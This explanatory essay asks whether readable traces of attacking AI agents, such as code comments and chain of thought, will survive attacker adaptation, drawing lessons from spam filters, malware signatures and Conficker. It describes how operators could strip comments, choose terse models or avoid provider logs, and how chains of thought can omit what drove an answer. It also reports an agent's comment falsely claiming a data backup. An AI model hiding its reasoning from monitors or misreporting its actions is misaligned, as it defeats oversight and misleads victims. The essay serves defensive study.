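# Will the readable reasoning of malicious AI agents survive once defenders look for it?

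## Which traces AI agents leave, and who can read or remove them

Attackers have begun to break into computer systems with AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps with little human help. These agents tend to leave readable text behind, such as code comments explaining why they chose a target. On 1 July 2026, Clark (2026), director of threat research at the cloud-security company Sysdig, advised defenders, "Intent is now legible — use it for your defense." The advice appeared in *JADEPUFFER*, an account of an extortion attack that an agent ran from start to finish.

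Attackers can read that advice too. Spammers and malware writers changed their methods once defenders had learned to recognise them, and the operator of an agent (the person or group directing it) could do the same. Three weeks later, Clark's colleague Morin was more guarded. In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, Morin (2026) wrote that AI-written attack code contains its own narration "for now", and she asked how long it would take attackers to fake the telltale marks of AI-written exploits. Whether the text stays readable and truthful once attackers know that defenders look for it depends on the kind of text, because an agent writes several kinds and different parties end up holding them.

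### How an agent works, and why it explains itself

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a request for an action such as running a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, so the model's earlier text stays in the prompt, at least until the harness condenses the history to save space.

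Before it replies, a current model usually writes a chain of thought (CoT), the text it produces while working towards an answer or action. It also writes messages to the user and text inside its tool calls, such as comments in code or lines that a script prints as it runs. Any of this text becomes a trace if it remains where someone else can read it.

AI agents explain what they are doing partly because of how models learn. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety institutes, argues that models pick up a strong habit of natural language from human writing and so use the chain of thought much as people use words. The other reason is product design, since people who hand work to an agent like to know what it is doing. The technology news site The Decoder, citing OpenAI's guide, reported that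 the company trained GPT-5 to sketch a plan first and then give short progress updates. Developers can set how often those updates come and what they contain. An attacker who uses the same model gets the same habits by default.

Some models, however, write almost no comments. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the comments that 88 models wrote while solving programming problems. Almost half the models spent more than a fifth of their output on comments, while a tenth spent less than 2%. Comments made up 0.1% of the output of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and 71.4% of the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though each solved about 81% of the problems. Clark's remark that language models annotate even throwaway code by default is true of many models, but an attacker could pick one that hardly comments at all.

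### Three places where the text ends up

Some of the text reaches the victim inside payloads, the code that an attacker delivers to a machine and runs there. Some is with the provider, the company that runs the model and can see its users' traffic. The rest is on the operator's own computer.

| Where the text lies | Who can read it | Who can alter or remove it | Does the agent need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
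| Victim's machine: payloads, commands, leftover files | The victim and its security firm, if they capture the payload and can decode it | The operator, freely before delivery; afterwards only by deleting what is on the machine | Usually not, though some models write worse code without comments |
| Provider's records: prompts, replies, chain of thought | The provider, unless it keeps no records | The provider; the operator chooses what to send but cannot edit the record | The live chain of thought, often yes on hard tasks; the stored copy, no |
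| Operator's machine: transcripts, notes, instructions | The operator, and anyone who seizes or gets into the machine | The operator, at any time | Notes and recent history, yes, while the attack lasts; old transcripts, no |

Most defenders will see only what reaches the victim's machine, and they may not see even that. Morin recommends hunting for narration as a pattern of behaviour rather than blocking it as a fixed signature, and only "if you're able to see the payloads". In the JADEPUFFER attack the payloads arrived encoded, so the comments became readable only after decoding. The operator fully controls this text until it is delivered, but can't alter or remove a copy in the defender's logs.

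Providers see much more. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. Anthropic's *Data usage* page says the standard retention period for commercial users of Claude Code, its coding agent, is 30 days. A provider may also be the only party with the full chain of thought. Bolin explains that in Codex, the user's machine receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt.

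Providers' view of these traces has gaps. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps no prompts or responses from eligible customers after processing a request. Automated checks still examine each request, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. In August 2026 it previewed a system that links related requests without showing their content to staff. An attacker who steals access to such a customer's account could benefit from the same privacy. An operator can also run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests.

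The operator's machine can hold the most complete record of an agent's actions, but that record is also the easiest to destroy. Claude Code saves session transcripts there in plain text. Anthropic says they include anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, and users can shorten that to one day. Outsiders see these files only if the operator is careless or investigators obtain the machine.

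The three places can overlap. Morin describes an attacker who used a victim's exposed model server to do the reasoning for an attack tool. The prompts and reasoning then pass through the victim's machine, so a victim who logs that traffic has the records a model provider would normally have.

### Text the agent needs and text it can do without

An agent's text can be divided into working text, which the model uses to decide what to do next, and accompanying text, which goes along with an action that would have happened anyway. An operator loses nothing by removing accompanying text, but removing working text makes the agent worse at its job.

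Korbak and colleagues make a similar distinction for the chain of thought, between a propensity to think out loud and a necessity to do so. The necessity comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. For each piece of text it produces, a transformer passes information upward through a fixed number of layers, and results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only as written text. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to go through the chain of thought at some point. Korbak and colleagues caution that although some of the reasoning must then appear in the text, the incriminating part may not.

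Code comments fall between the two. A computer ignores them when running a program, but the model reads its own comments as it writes the next lines. Pan and colleagues instructed 14 models to write no comments and compared the results with each model's normal performance. The share of problems solved fell by 14.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, and by 13.6 points for GPT-5.4-Nano. It fell by 0.3 points for Grok-4.1-Fast, which is within noise. The models with the largest drops normally opened their programs with a block of comments.

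A further experiment suggests why. When the researchers placed a correct comment block from a stronger model at the start of a weaker model's answer, the weaker model's success rate rose by 17.2 points on average. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. The content of the comments clearly affects the code that follows, at least in programming exercises (nobody ran this test on intrusions). But performance suffers only when the model has to write without comments. The operator can remove them from finished code with very little effort, so even if a model needs its comments, the victim can't count on always seeing them.

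The chain of thought looks more durable, and it is the text that AI companies most want to read. They read it with a monitor, which is a person or model that reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both and flags what looks harmful. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a behaviour of interest from what it is shown. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that monitorability requires legibility, meaning that a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed.

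Coverage can fail even when a model needs its chain of thought. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed this with difficult medical diagnoses in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models the same case with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex, and counted the correct answers. If *p* is the success rate with the detail and *q* is the rate without it, at least (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the correct answers given with the detail depended on it. For a model that is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, that share is one fifth. A fully monitorable chain of thought should mention the detail's influence in at least that share of those answers.

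The researchers then kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right answer without a chain of thought, so the text could not have been just a justification for an answer the model had already reached. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either influence. A model can therefore need the text for one part of a problem while another factor affects its answer without appearing in the text.

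Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that monitoring works better when what the monitor looks for takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, provided nobody has trained or steered the model to hide it. If they are right, monitoring would probably work better for some parts of an intrusion than for others. Finding a route through an unfamiliar network takes a lot of reasoning, but the operator's instructions may already give the reason for the attack, so the agent wouldn't need to work it out.

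### Signs of AI and signs of harm

Clark treated the large number of comments in the attack code as evidence that an AI had written it, since people rarely annotate a command they will use once. Clark also used the content of the comments, such as a remark ranking databases by value, as evidence of what the attacker wanted. Only the content is narrated intent, a trace that states the purpose of an action.

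The number of comments is a poor guide to harm. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared ordinary code changes that five commercial agents and human programmers submitted to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Comments made up 7.6% of the added lines in the median change from Claude Code, 6.5% for GitHub Copilot, 4.2% for Cursor, and zero for Codex, Devin and the human programmers. An alert triggered by comments would flag a good deal of harmless work by Claude Code and miss much of what Codex writes.

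Content is better evidence, but it can still mislead. Security staff use agents to probe their own systems, and OpenAI warns developers that defensive and offensive work "can initially look similar". The agent's narration can also be wrong. According to a comment in the JADEPUFFER code, the attacker had backed up the victim's data, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. A victim who believed the comment might have paid to recover data the attacker didn't have.

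### What it means for a signal to erode

A detection signal is any observable feature that defenders use to tell an attack from ordinary activity. A signal erodes when the share of attacks it catches falls over time. To see why, one also needs to know what share of attacks show the signal at all and how many false alarms it raises.

The share of attacks that show a signal, the share that defenders catch, and the number of false alarms can change independently. If every attacking agent keeps writing comments but operators encode their payloads better, the same share of attacks will show the signal, but defenders will catch fewer of them. False alarms can also make a signal useless even if the attacks don't change. Suppose a company runs a million scripts, 100 of them malicious, and a rule flags half of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. It raises 50 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.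 If harmless agents come to write more like attacking ones, false alarms will increase until someone switches the rule off.

Field data on the first figure are somewhat suspect. Investigators often recognise an AI-run attack by its narration, so a count of known AI-run attacks will overstate how common narration is. Attacks by agents that don't narrate may be recorded as human work or go unnoticed.

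AI developers, as well as attackers, can make a signal fade. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the company used to instruct Claude Code to write no comments by default, because older models often got them wrong. For its newer models, it replaced this with an instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that its latest models may skip the summary after a tool call, and that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes gives few progress updates during long runs. Claude Opus 5, however, tends to write at length. None of these changes had anything to do with hiding attacks, and some increase the amount of text an agent leaves while others reduce it.

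Developers could also make the chain of thought less informative by accident, and Korbak and colleagues list several ways this could happen. More training that rewards only results could let the text drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding a model for shorter or more presentable reasoning could remove the revealing parts. New model designs might do much of their reasoning in internal numbers and produce little of it as text.

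Comparing attack code with harmless code from the same model can help show why comments disappear. If they disappear from both in the same months, the model or its harness has probably changed, but if they disappear only from attack code, the attackers are more likely the cause. This comparison doesn't work when attackers switch to another model, which they may do because of its price or weaker safeguards, without considering what comments it writes.

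## Spam filters: how long individual rules kept working

AI-run attacks are too recent for anyone to measure how quickly their telltale features fade. But spam archives go back to 1998, and old versions of the filters survive, so researchers can run old filters on new spam and new filters on old spam. The main studies used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter whose rules spammers could read.

### How a filter adds up its evidence

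SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules, such as one for subject lines written entirely in capitals and another for common misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule has a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules a message matches and treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.0 (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*).

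Suppose a filter adds 1.5 points for capitals in the subject line, 2.5 for a misspelled drug name and 1.3 for an impossible date. A message with all three signs scores 5.3, and the filter blocks it. If the sender writes the subject line normally, the score falls to 3.8 and the message gets through, although the other two signs are still there. A spammer therefore only has to remove enough signs to get under the threshold, and will probably start with the ones that are easiest to change.

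A Bayesian filter, the kind that the programmer Paul Graham (2002) popularised in *A Plan for Spam*, learns from a user's own mail which words are typical of spam, instead of using a list of rules written by people. If a word appears in 19% of the user's spam and 1% of their legitimate mail, the filter gives it a spam probability of 95%, because 19 of every 20 messages containing the word would be spam if the user received equal amounts of each kind of mail. As Graham describes it, the filter scores a new message by combining the 15 or 20 word probabilities furthest from 50% into one figure.

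With only three words, whose probabilities are *a*, *b* and *c*, the usual formula is:

*P* = *abc* / (*abc* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose a message contains two suspicious words, with spam probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, and one fairly innocent word, at 0.20. The top of the fraction is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171. The bottom is that number plus 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.004. The result is 0.171/0.175, or about 98%, so the innocent word hardly helps the sender. The formula assumes that each word is independent evidence, which is not really true of language, but the method still worked very well.

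### What happened to SpamAssassin's rules

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Georgia Tech computer scientists Calton Pu and Steve Webb traced how spammers changed their methods. They ran 495 tests from the spam filter SpamAssassin on about three years of messages from SpamArchive, a collection drawn from many sources, and tracked the share of each month's spam that matched each test. Irwin and Friedman, who repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, report that the collection averaged 38,889 messages a month, which comes to about 1.4 million over three years.

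Pu and Webb found that 236 of the tests (48%) went extinct within about three years, meaning that their matches fell to zero or close to it. Another 64 (13%) kept a steady share of matches through to the end, a pattern they called co-existence. The remaining 195 (39%) varied a lot or mixed the two patterns. Excluding these, almost four in five tests went extinct.

Irwin and Friedman got a similar figure for extinction from 169,274 messages collected between 2003 and 2007. In their data, 51% of tests went extinct, 31% co-existed and 18% were mixed. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because Pu and Webb never published their method for sorting the tests. Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own, which also counts a test as extinct if it hardly ever matched anything.

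Pu and Webb thought that filters had driven some of the techniques out of use. Their main example was the use of HTML, the formatting language of web pages and many emails, to disguise words from filters while keeping them readable to people. These tricks became common in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Guerra and colleagues compared the decline with SpamAssassin's release dates. They found that rules against the tricks first appeared in the June 2004 release, and took this as support for Pu and Webb's explanation. But the decline had begun about six months earlier, so SpamAssassin can hardly have started it, though other filters may have.

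In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, replaced ordinary letters with numeric HTML codes. Honest senders almost never do this, so it was easy to detect, and by 2004 the share had fallen to zero. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible HTML marks rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could split words in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

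Other techniques survived even though filters had rules against them. Pu and Webb noticed that illegal characters in subject lines stayed in use, and suggested that this might depend on conditions outside the contest between spammers and filters. Guerra and colleagues saw the same thing in data covering a longer period. They tested six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages from 1998 to 2010, and compared how common each feature was before and after a rule against it was released. Some of the largest falls and rises are below.

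| What the rule looks for | Year of release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid message number in Outlook's style | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Instructions for getting off the mailing list | 2002 | 11% | 0% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
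| Sending computer gives a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives a string of four numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Spammers could easily change most of the features that nearly disappeared. For example, they could type a subject line in lower case without losing sales. Several of the features that spread come from the way a sending computer introduces itself to the mail server, and in those years spammers were moving to networks of hijacked computers, many of them in people's homes. Those rules probably caught more spam because spammers had changed how they sent it, regardless of what individual spammers knew about the rules.

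These before-and-after figures can't show on their own that a rule caused a decline. Developers write rules against the spam that is common at the time, and kinds of spam would go out of fashion even if nobody filtered them. Guerra and colleagues have stronger evidence for the releases as a whole. The average number of matches for each release's new rules peaked around the year the release came out and then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release in over 65% of spam messages from 2006, but in under 30% of those from 2007. This fast drop partly reflects how well the 2009 release did on the same mail.

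The filter's developers also removed many of their own rules. Of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release, 347 (53%) were gone nine months later. The July 2003 release lost 53% of its rules in 11 months, and the June 2004 release lost 26% in a year. The next two releases lost 46% in 19 months and 40% in 29 months. Some of these rules may have raised too many false alarms or been replaced by better versions, so the figures may overstate how many stopped matching spam.

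Many spammers didn't adapt at all. Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which SpamAssassin releases recognised them, and one large group often got past the filters of 2002 to 2004 but hardly ever past those of 2007 and 2009. This group still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began catching it. About another fifth was spam they call "classical", which even the older releases mostly recognised. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old bulk-mailing software or still believed in their old methods.

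An earlier study by Terry Sullivan went further, calling the volatility of spam a myth. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan reduced SpamAssassin's results for 2,500 messages to two dimensions. One stayed stable over time and accounted for 70% of the information, while the other changed and accounted for 16%. The sample was small, but the result fits the large amount of old-fashioned spam still around in 2010. A rule can stop catching most spam from spammers who pay attention and still catch spam from the others for years.

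### Graham's argument that spammers can't hide the message

In 2002, Graham argued that filters could beat spam for good by reading the content of the mail. Spammers had got around every other barrier, but "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is." If software could recognise that message, he reasoned, they could not get around it. In the same essay, he noted that the word "click" alone would catch 79.7% of the spam he had collected.

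A year later the argument was holding up. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that spammers had begun to design messages to beat Bayesian filters, but that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. He thought spammers could get past such a filter only by using fewer words typical of spam or adding more words typical of legitimate email.

Adding innocent words to spam can work very well if the sender knows which ones to add. In Graham's mail, the word "deduce" had a spam probability of 3%. Adding two words like that to the three-word message above would lower its spam probability from 98% to about 4%. But the sender has to guess which words to use, because they differ from person to person. "Deduce" might do nothing for someone who never receives mail about programming or mathematics. Added words are therefore a bigger danger to a filter that millions of people share, since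 a sender who finds the right ones can use them on everyone.

Image spam was a more serious problem for Graham's argument. Spammers put the advertisement in a picture, which people could read but text filters could not, and surrounded it with random, harmless text. The security company Kaspersky singled out 2006 as a year of "graphical technologies in spam". Software that could read text in pictures was too slow for mail servers, so filters compared each picture with known spam images. Spammers then made every copy slightly different.

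Graham was right that the message had to reach the reader, but he needed a filter that could read everything a person could, and the filters of 2006 couldn't. Spammers could also make the message very short. In all but one month over three years, between 85% and 95% of messages in SpamArchive contained at least one web link. Spammers kept the link because they needed the reader to see it. But plenty of honest mail has links too, so a link alone was weak evidence of spam, and a filter had to evaluate where it led.

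An attacking agent's code comments don't get even this much protection, because the attack works whether or not anyone reads them. Graham's argument applies better to the commands, which the operator has to deliver.

### Filtering as a game

A filter trained on old mail works well on new mail if the new mail is similar, but spammers have an incentive to make it different. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering mathematically as a game between a classifier (the filter) and an adversary (the spammer).

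The filter's correct decisions count as gains and its mistakes as losses, and blocking a wanted email usually does more harm than letting a piece of spam through. Collecting evidence can also use up resources. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change made to disguise it. The loss is almost nothing for changing the capitals in a subject line, but removing the product's name may eliminate most of the sales.

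Let *V* be how much more a spammer earns from a message that gets through the filter than from one that is blocked, and let *W* be the cost of the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through. The spammer makes the changes if *W* is smaller than *V*. If *W* is larger, the spammer is better off leaving the message alone and letting the filter block it.

Suppose a filter blocks every message containing the word "click", which appeared in 80% of last month's spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Suppose also that the senders of three-quarters of the spam containing the word can drop it for less than *V*. Once they do, the filter catches only 20% of spam and still blocks 2% of legitimate mail. The filter's developers measured the 80% correctly, but they used messages sent before spammers had a reason to avoid the word.

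Dalvi and colleagues' solution was a filter that calculates the spammer's best response in advance. When a message looks innocent, the filter also checks whether a spammer could have produced it by making easy changes to a message that an ordinary filter would block. If so, it rates the message as more suspicious. In their experiments with spam, it did far better than a filter trained in the standard way.

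The model assumes that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough to evade a filter. They developed efficient methods for doing this against linear classifiers and showed that they worked on real spam data. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. SpamAssassin's scoring system works this way, and so does a simple Bayesian filter if the word probabilities are converted to logarithms, which are added rather than multiplied.

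### How spammers tested their messages

In practice, spammers could learn a good deal without any mathematics. Anyone could run SpamAssassin at home to see a draft's score, or open an account with a big email service and send messages to it to see which ones reached the inbox. An excerpt in Scientific American from Finn Brunton's book on the history of spam describes evidence that the people behind one network of hijacked computers used Hotmail and Yahoo in this way to adjust new campaigns. Each computer in the network sent an average of 152 messages a minute, and one campaign went to around 400 million addresses in three weeks, so a few hundred test messages would have added very little to the total.

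Spammers adapted to some filtering techniques within a week of their going live at Hotmail, even though the techniques had worked well on years of stored mail. That is far faster than most SpamAssassin rules declined, probably because Hotmail was such a large target that beating its filter was worth a special effort. Spammers also began to combine their tricks. According to notes on an Apache wiki from a 2004 talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft, spam messages used an average of 1.33 evasion tricks in 2003 and 1.73 a year later.

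A spammer can learn much less about a personal Bayesian filter, because it depends on one user's mail, which the spammer can't see, and testing messages on another account helps little. Graham's very high success rate came from a filter of this kind, so it is probably better evidence about personal filters than about those of large email services.

### What filters relied on besides wording

Large services partly made up for this by learning faster. Hotmail eventually asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or legitimate, which gave it fresh examples to train on. New tricks then stopped working sooner, but spammers could still change their wording whenever they liked.

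Filters therefore put more weight on features that a sender couldn't simply rewrite. One was the sending computer's internet address. Shared blacklists recorded addresses that had sent spam, so mail servers could refuse everything from them. Spammers responded by sending tens of millions of messages from an address before the blacklists included it, or by renting hijacked computers, which one supplier offered for $3 a month each. A new address was cheap, but still more expensive than changing a word.

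Email services also adopted systems that let a receiving server check whether a message really came from the domain it claimed (the part of an email address after the @ sign). Spammers adopted one of these systems, Sender ID, before most honest senders did, because they could register a new domain and prove that it was theirs. Passing the check therefore didn't show that a message was harmless. But the check made it harder to impersonate a bank or shop, and it let filters build up a record for each domain, so a spammer with a new domain started without a good record.

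## Malware signatures and Conficker's domain lists

Early antivirus programs worked much like early spam filters, by looking for features copied from known examples. Malware writers had an advantage over spammers because their programs only had to run, not make sense to a reader, and a huge number of different files can do exactly the same thing when they run.

### Byte signatures, hashes and packers

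A byte signature is a sequence of bytes that analysts copy from a malicious file and don't expect to find in harmless ones. Antivirus programs search other files for that sequence. A file hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from an entire file. Defenders compare it with the hashes of known malware.

A matching hash is very strong evidence that two files are identical, because different files almost never share one. But changing a single bit produces an entirely different hash, so an attacker can prevent a match by adding one meaningless byte to the end of the file. A byte signature would still match, because the copied sequence is still in the file.

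Virus writers got around byte signatures by changing nearly all of a virus's bytes from one copy to the next. In the late 1980s, the Cascade virus encrypted most of its own code with a key that varied from file to file. Only the short routine that decrypted the rest stayed the same, so antivirus programs searched for that. In 1990, the 1260 virus varied the decryption routine as well. By 1992, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger had released the Mutation Engine, a ready-made component that let other people's viruses do the same.

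People who can't write such code themselves can get a similar result with a packer, which compresses or encrypts a finished program and attaches a small routine that unpacks it in memory. Repacking the program with different settings produces a new file that behaves the same way. Honest developers use packers too, so defenders can't block every packed file. They have to unpack the file or watch it run, which takes far more work than comparing two hashes.

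The Conficker worm, which began to spread in November 2008, had two layers of packing. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran describe removing the first layer, made with UPX, a widely used free packer, and finding a second underneath. They wrote that they had not seen so many antivirus tools do so consistently badly on variants of one program since the Storm outbreak of 2007.

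### How long a file hash lasts

By 2010, some malware sellers were changing their files on a schedule. That August, ten of the most widely distributed families on services that installed malware for a fee changed their files every 6.5 days on average. A fake antivirus product called Securitysuite changed more than twice a day. A service called Zlob apparently built a new file for each request. It answered 27 requests in a row with 27 working files, all the same size but each with a different hash.

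The most quoted figures come from the telecoms company Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches. The 2015 report estimated that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to a single organisation, according to Unit 42's *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that supplied some of the data. The 2016 report found that 99% of malware hashes "are only seen for 58 seconds or ...", according to Unit 42's *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*. Of the almost 3.8 million hashes in that report, only about 20,000, or 0.5%, appeared at more than one organisation, according to Chuvakin's *Highlights of the Verizon Data Breach Report 2016* (2016). A company that blocked the hashes from another company's attack would therefore rarely have stopped anything.

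Attackers were changing the file every time as a matter of routine, so most hashes were out of date before a defender could use them. These figures don't show attackers reacting to defenders' lists, because nobody can analyse a file, publish its hash and get that hash onto other people's machines in 58 seconds. The figures also depend on where the security companies had sensors, and a file that vanished from their data may still have been in use elsewhere.

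A few files did circulate widely. Palo Alto Networks contributed data on 38 million connections that carried 2.7 million different samples, an average of about 14 connections per sample. Most samples appeared only a few times, so some must have appeared far more than 14 times, and a list of hashes could still catch those.

### How Conficker chose its domains

Conficker's history is easier to date than that of most spam tricks because defenders recorded both their own moves and the worm's new versions. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers, and Conficker spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks before the worm appeared. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that wait for instructions.

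Most earlier botnets looked for their instructions at a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker generated a new list of 250 domains every day. It fed the date into a random number generator and used the output to make names of random letters, with endings such as .com and .org. The same date always produced the same output, so every infected machine had the same list on the same day. The worm's author could calculate the list too, register one of the domains and put a file there for the machines to download.

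Anyone who extracted the generator from the worm could compute its domain names for any future date. Several researchers did this fairly easily, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security. They began registering the names before the author could. Infected machines then contacted the researchers' servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded the machines' addresses. The researchers couldn't send the machines any commands, because the worm only ran files with the author's digital signature.

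Registering every name was expensive. The second version of the worm added 250 names a day, for a total of 500, and buying them at normal prices would have cost thousands of dollars a day, according to Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009). In November 2008, the security company FireEye had spent several weeks registering the domains of another botnet, Srizbi, but stopped because of the cost. Srizbi was sending spam again a day later, according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*.

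In early February 2009, researchers met in Atlanta with ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, and the companies that run .com, .org and other domain endings. The companies agreed to block Conficker's names themselves, and ICANN waived its fees. The dates below are for Conficker versions labeled with the letters common among researchers, which differ from Microsoft's.

| Date | Move | Days since the previous move |
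|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | Version A appears, with 250 names a day under 5 endings | – |
| 29 December 2008 | Version B appears, with a separate list of 250 names a day under 8 endings | 38 |
| 3 February 2009 | Defenders meet in Atlanta and agree to block the names together | 36 |
| 12 February 2009 | Defenders announce the effort, with all names for the next 10 days secured | 9 |
| 16 February 2009 | Version B++ appears and can receive updates without using a domain | 4 |
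| 4 March 2009 | Researchers identify version C, with 50,000 names a day under 110 endings | 16 |
| 1 April 2009 | Version C starts using its new list | 28 |
| 7 April 2009 | Version E spreads directly between infected machines | 6 |

The jump from 250 names to 50,000 therefore came about four weeks after the Atlanta meeting and just under three weeks after the public announcement. These are dates of detection, so the author finished each version somewhat earlier. Sources also disagree by a few days. The Rendon Group gives both 16 and 20 February for B++. The later date can't be right, because SRI International, the research institute where Porras worked, published a description of B++ on 18 February, according to its *Conficker Diary* (2009). For version C, the Rendon Group gives late February in its text and 4 March in its table. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) also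 gives 4 March.

### Was the longer list a response to the blocking?

The case that defenders caused the change is much stronger for Conficker than for SpamAssassin's rules. Spam features could fade for many reasons, but it is hard to see why anyone would increase the number of domain names two-hundredfold and spread them over more than 100 domain endings except to make it impractical for defenders to register them in advance. SRI's analysts called version C a direct retort to the blocking, and the Rendon Group also describes the longer list as a response to it.

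The exact reaction time is less certain, because the author may have known about the blocking before the meeting. Individual researchers had been registering names since December, and the author could have seen that the names were taken. SRI published its analysis of versions A and B on 4 February, and a news article two days later mentioned plans to register the domains. The author clearly followed security research closely, since version B used MD6, a cryptographic method that researchers had published only eleven weeks before. Some defenders worried that the author was reading their mailing list, which had at least 300 members by late March.

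Piscitello (2010) concluded in *Conficker Summary and Review*, written for ICANN, that blocking names in advance "does not scale". At the prices Microsoft described, each day's 50,000 names would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. With fees waived, the main problem was coordination. ICANN had to contact more than 100 national registries, some of which wanted a court order before they would block anything. The random names also sometimes matched real websites. Millions of infected computers were due to contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March, so the airline had to redirect the domain beforehand.

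The longer list had a drawback for the author too. Version A tried every name on its list, so a single name that defenders missed could reach any infected machine that was online that day. A machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, or 1% of them. If the machines chose at random, one missed name would reach about 1% of them in a day. With *k* missed names, all in the author's hands, the share would be roughly

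1 − 0.99^*k*

which comes to 63% for 100 names. The author would have needed many registrations, or a lot of patience, to reach most of the machines. Some defenders suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to keep them busy while the machines learned to pass updates directly to one another.

Later events fit that suspicion but don't prove it. According to the Rendon Group, defenders blocked all the domain names on 1 April. Six days later, version E reached the machines that had version C, without using any domains. It installed a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software.

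Defenders did better against the older versions. Their known failures were two domain names they forgot to register, on 10 and 17 March, which let more machines move to version C. Nearly a million machines moved in all. Several million others stayed on versions A and B, and Conficker's author did not regain control of them in the period the Rendon Group's report covers.

### Changing a fingerprint for every connection

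Conficker's author changed the worm's list of domains by releasing a new version. Attackers who build this kind of variation into their software don't have to respond to each block. Akamai, which carries a large share of web traffic and sells protection against automated visitors, recorded an example of this in 2018 and 2019.

When a program opens an encrypted connection to a website, it first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so a website can hash the list and use the result as a fingerprint. A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but sends a scripting tool's list is probably not Chrome. Researchers had worked on the idea since 2009, and the software company Salesforce released a free tool for it in 2017.

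Akamai's *Bots Tampering With TLS to Avoid Detection* (15 May 2019, according to SC Media's *Spike in Bots using 'Cipher Stunting' to avoid threat detection*) reports that Akamai saw 18,652 distinct fingerprints worldwide in August 2018. In early September, it began to see automated programs that randomly shuffled their cipher lists, which gave them a different fingerprint each time. Many of their targets were airlines, banks and dating sites. The number of distinct fingerprints reached 255 million by the end of October and 1,355,334,179 by the end of February 2019.

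Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Messing with Encryption Traffic to Evade Detection* reported this as a rise in the number of fingerprints from 19,000 to 1.4 billion. That may be right, but Akamai describes the first figure as distinct fingerprints and the later ones as "tampering", so the later figures might include repeats. A billion distinct fingerprints would be possible, because a list of just 13 methods can be ordered in about 6.2 billion ways.

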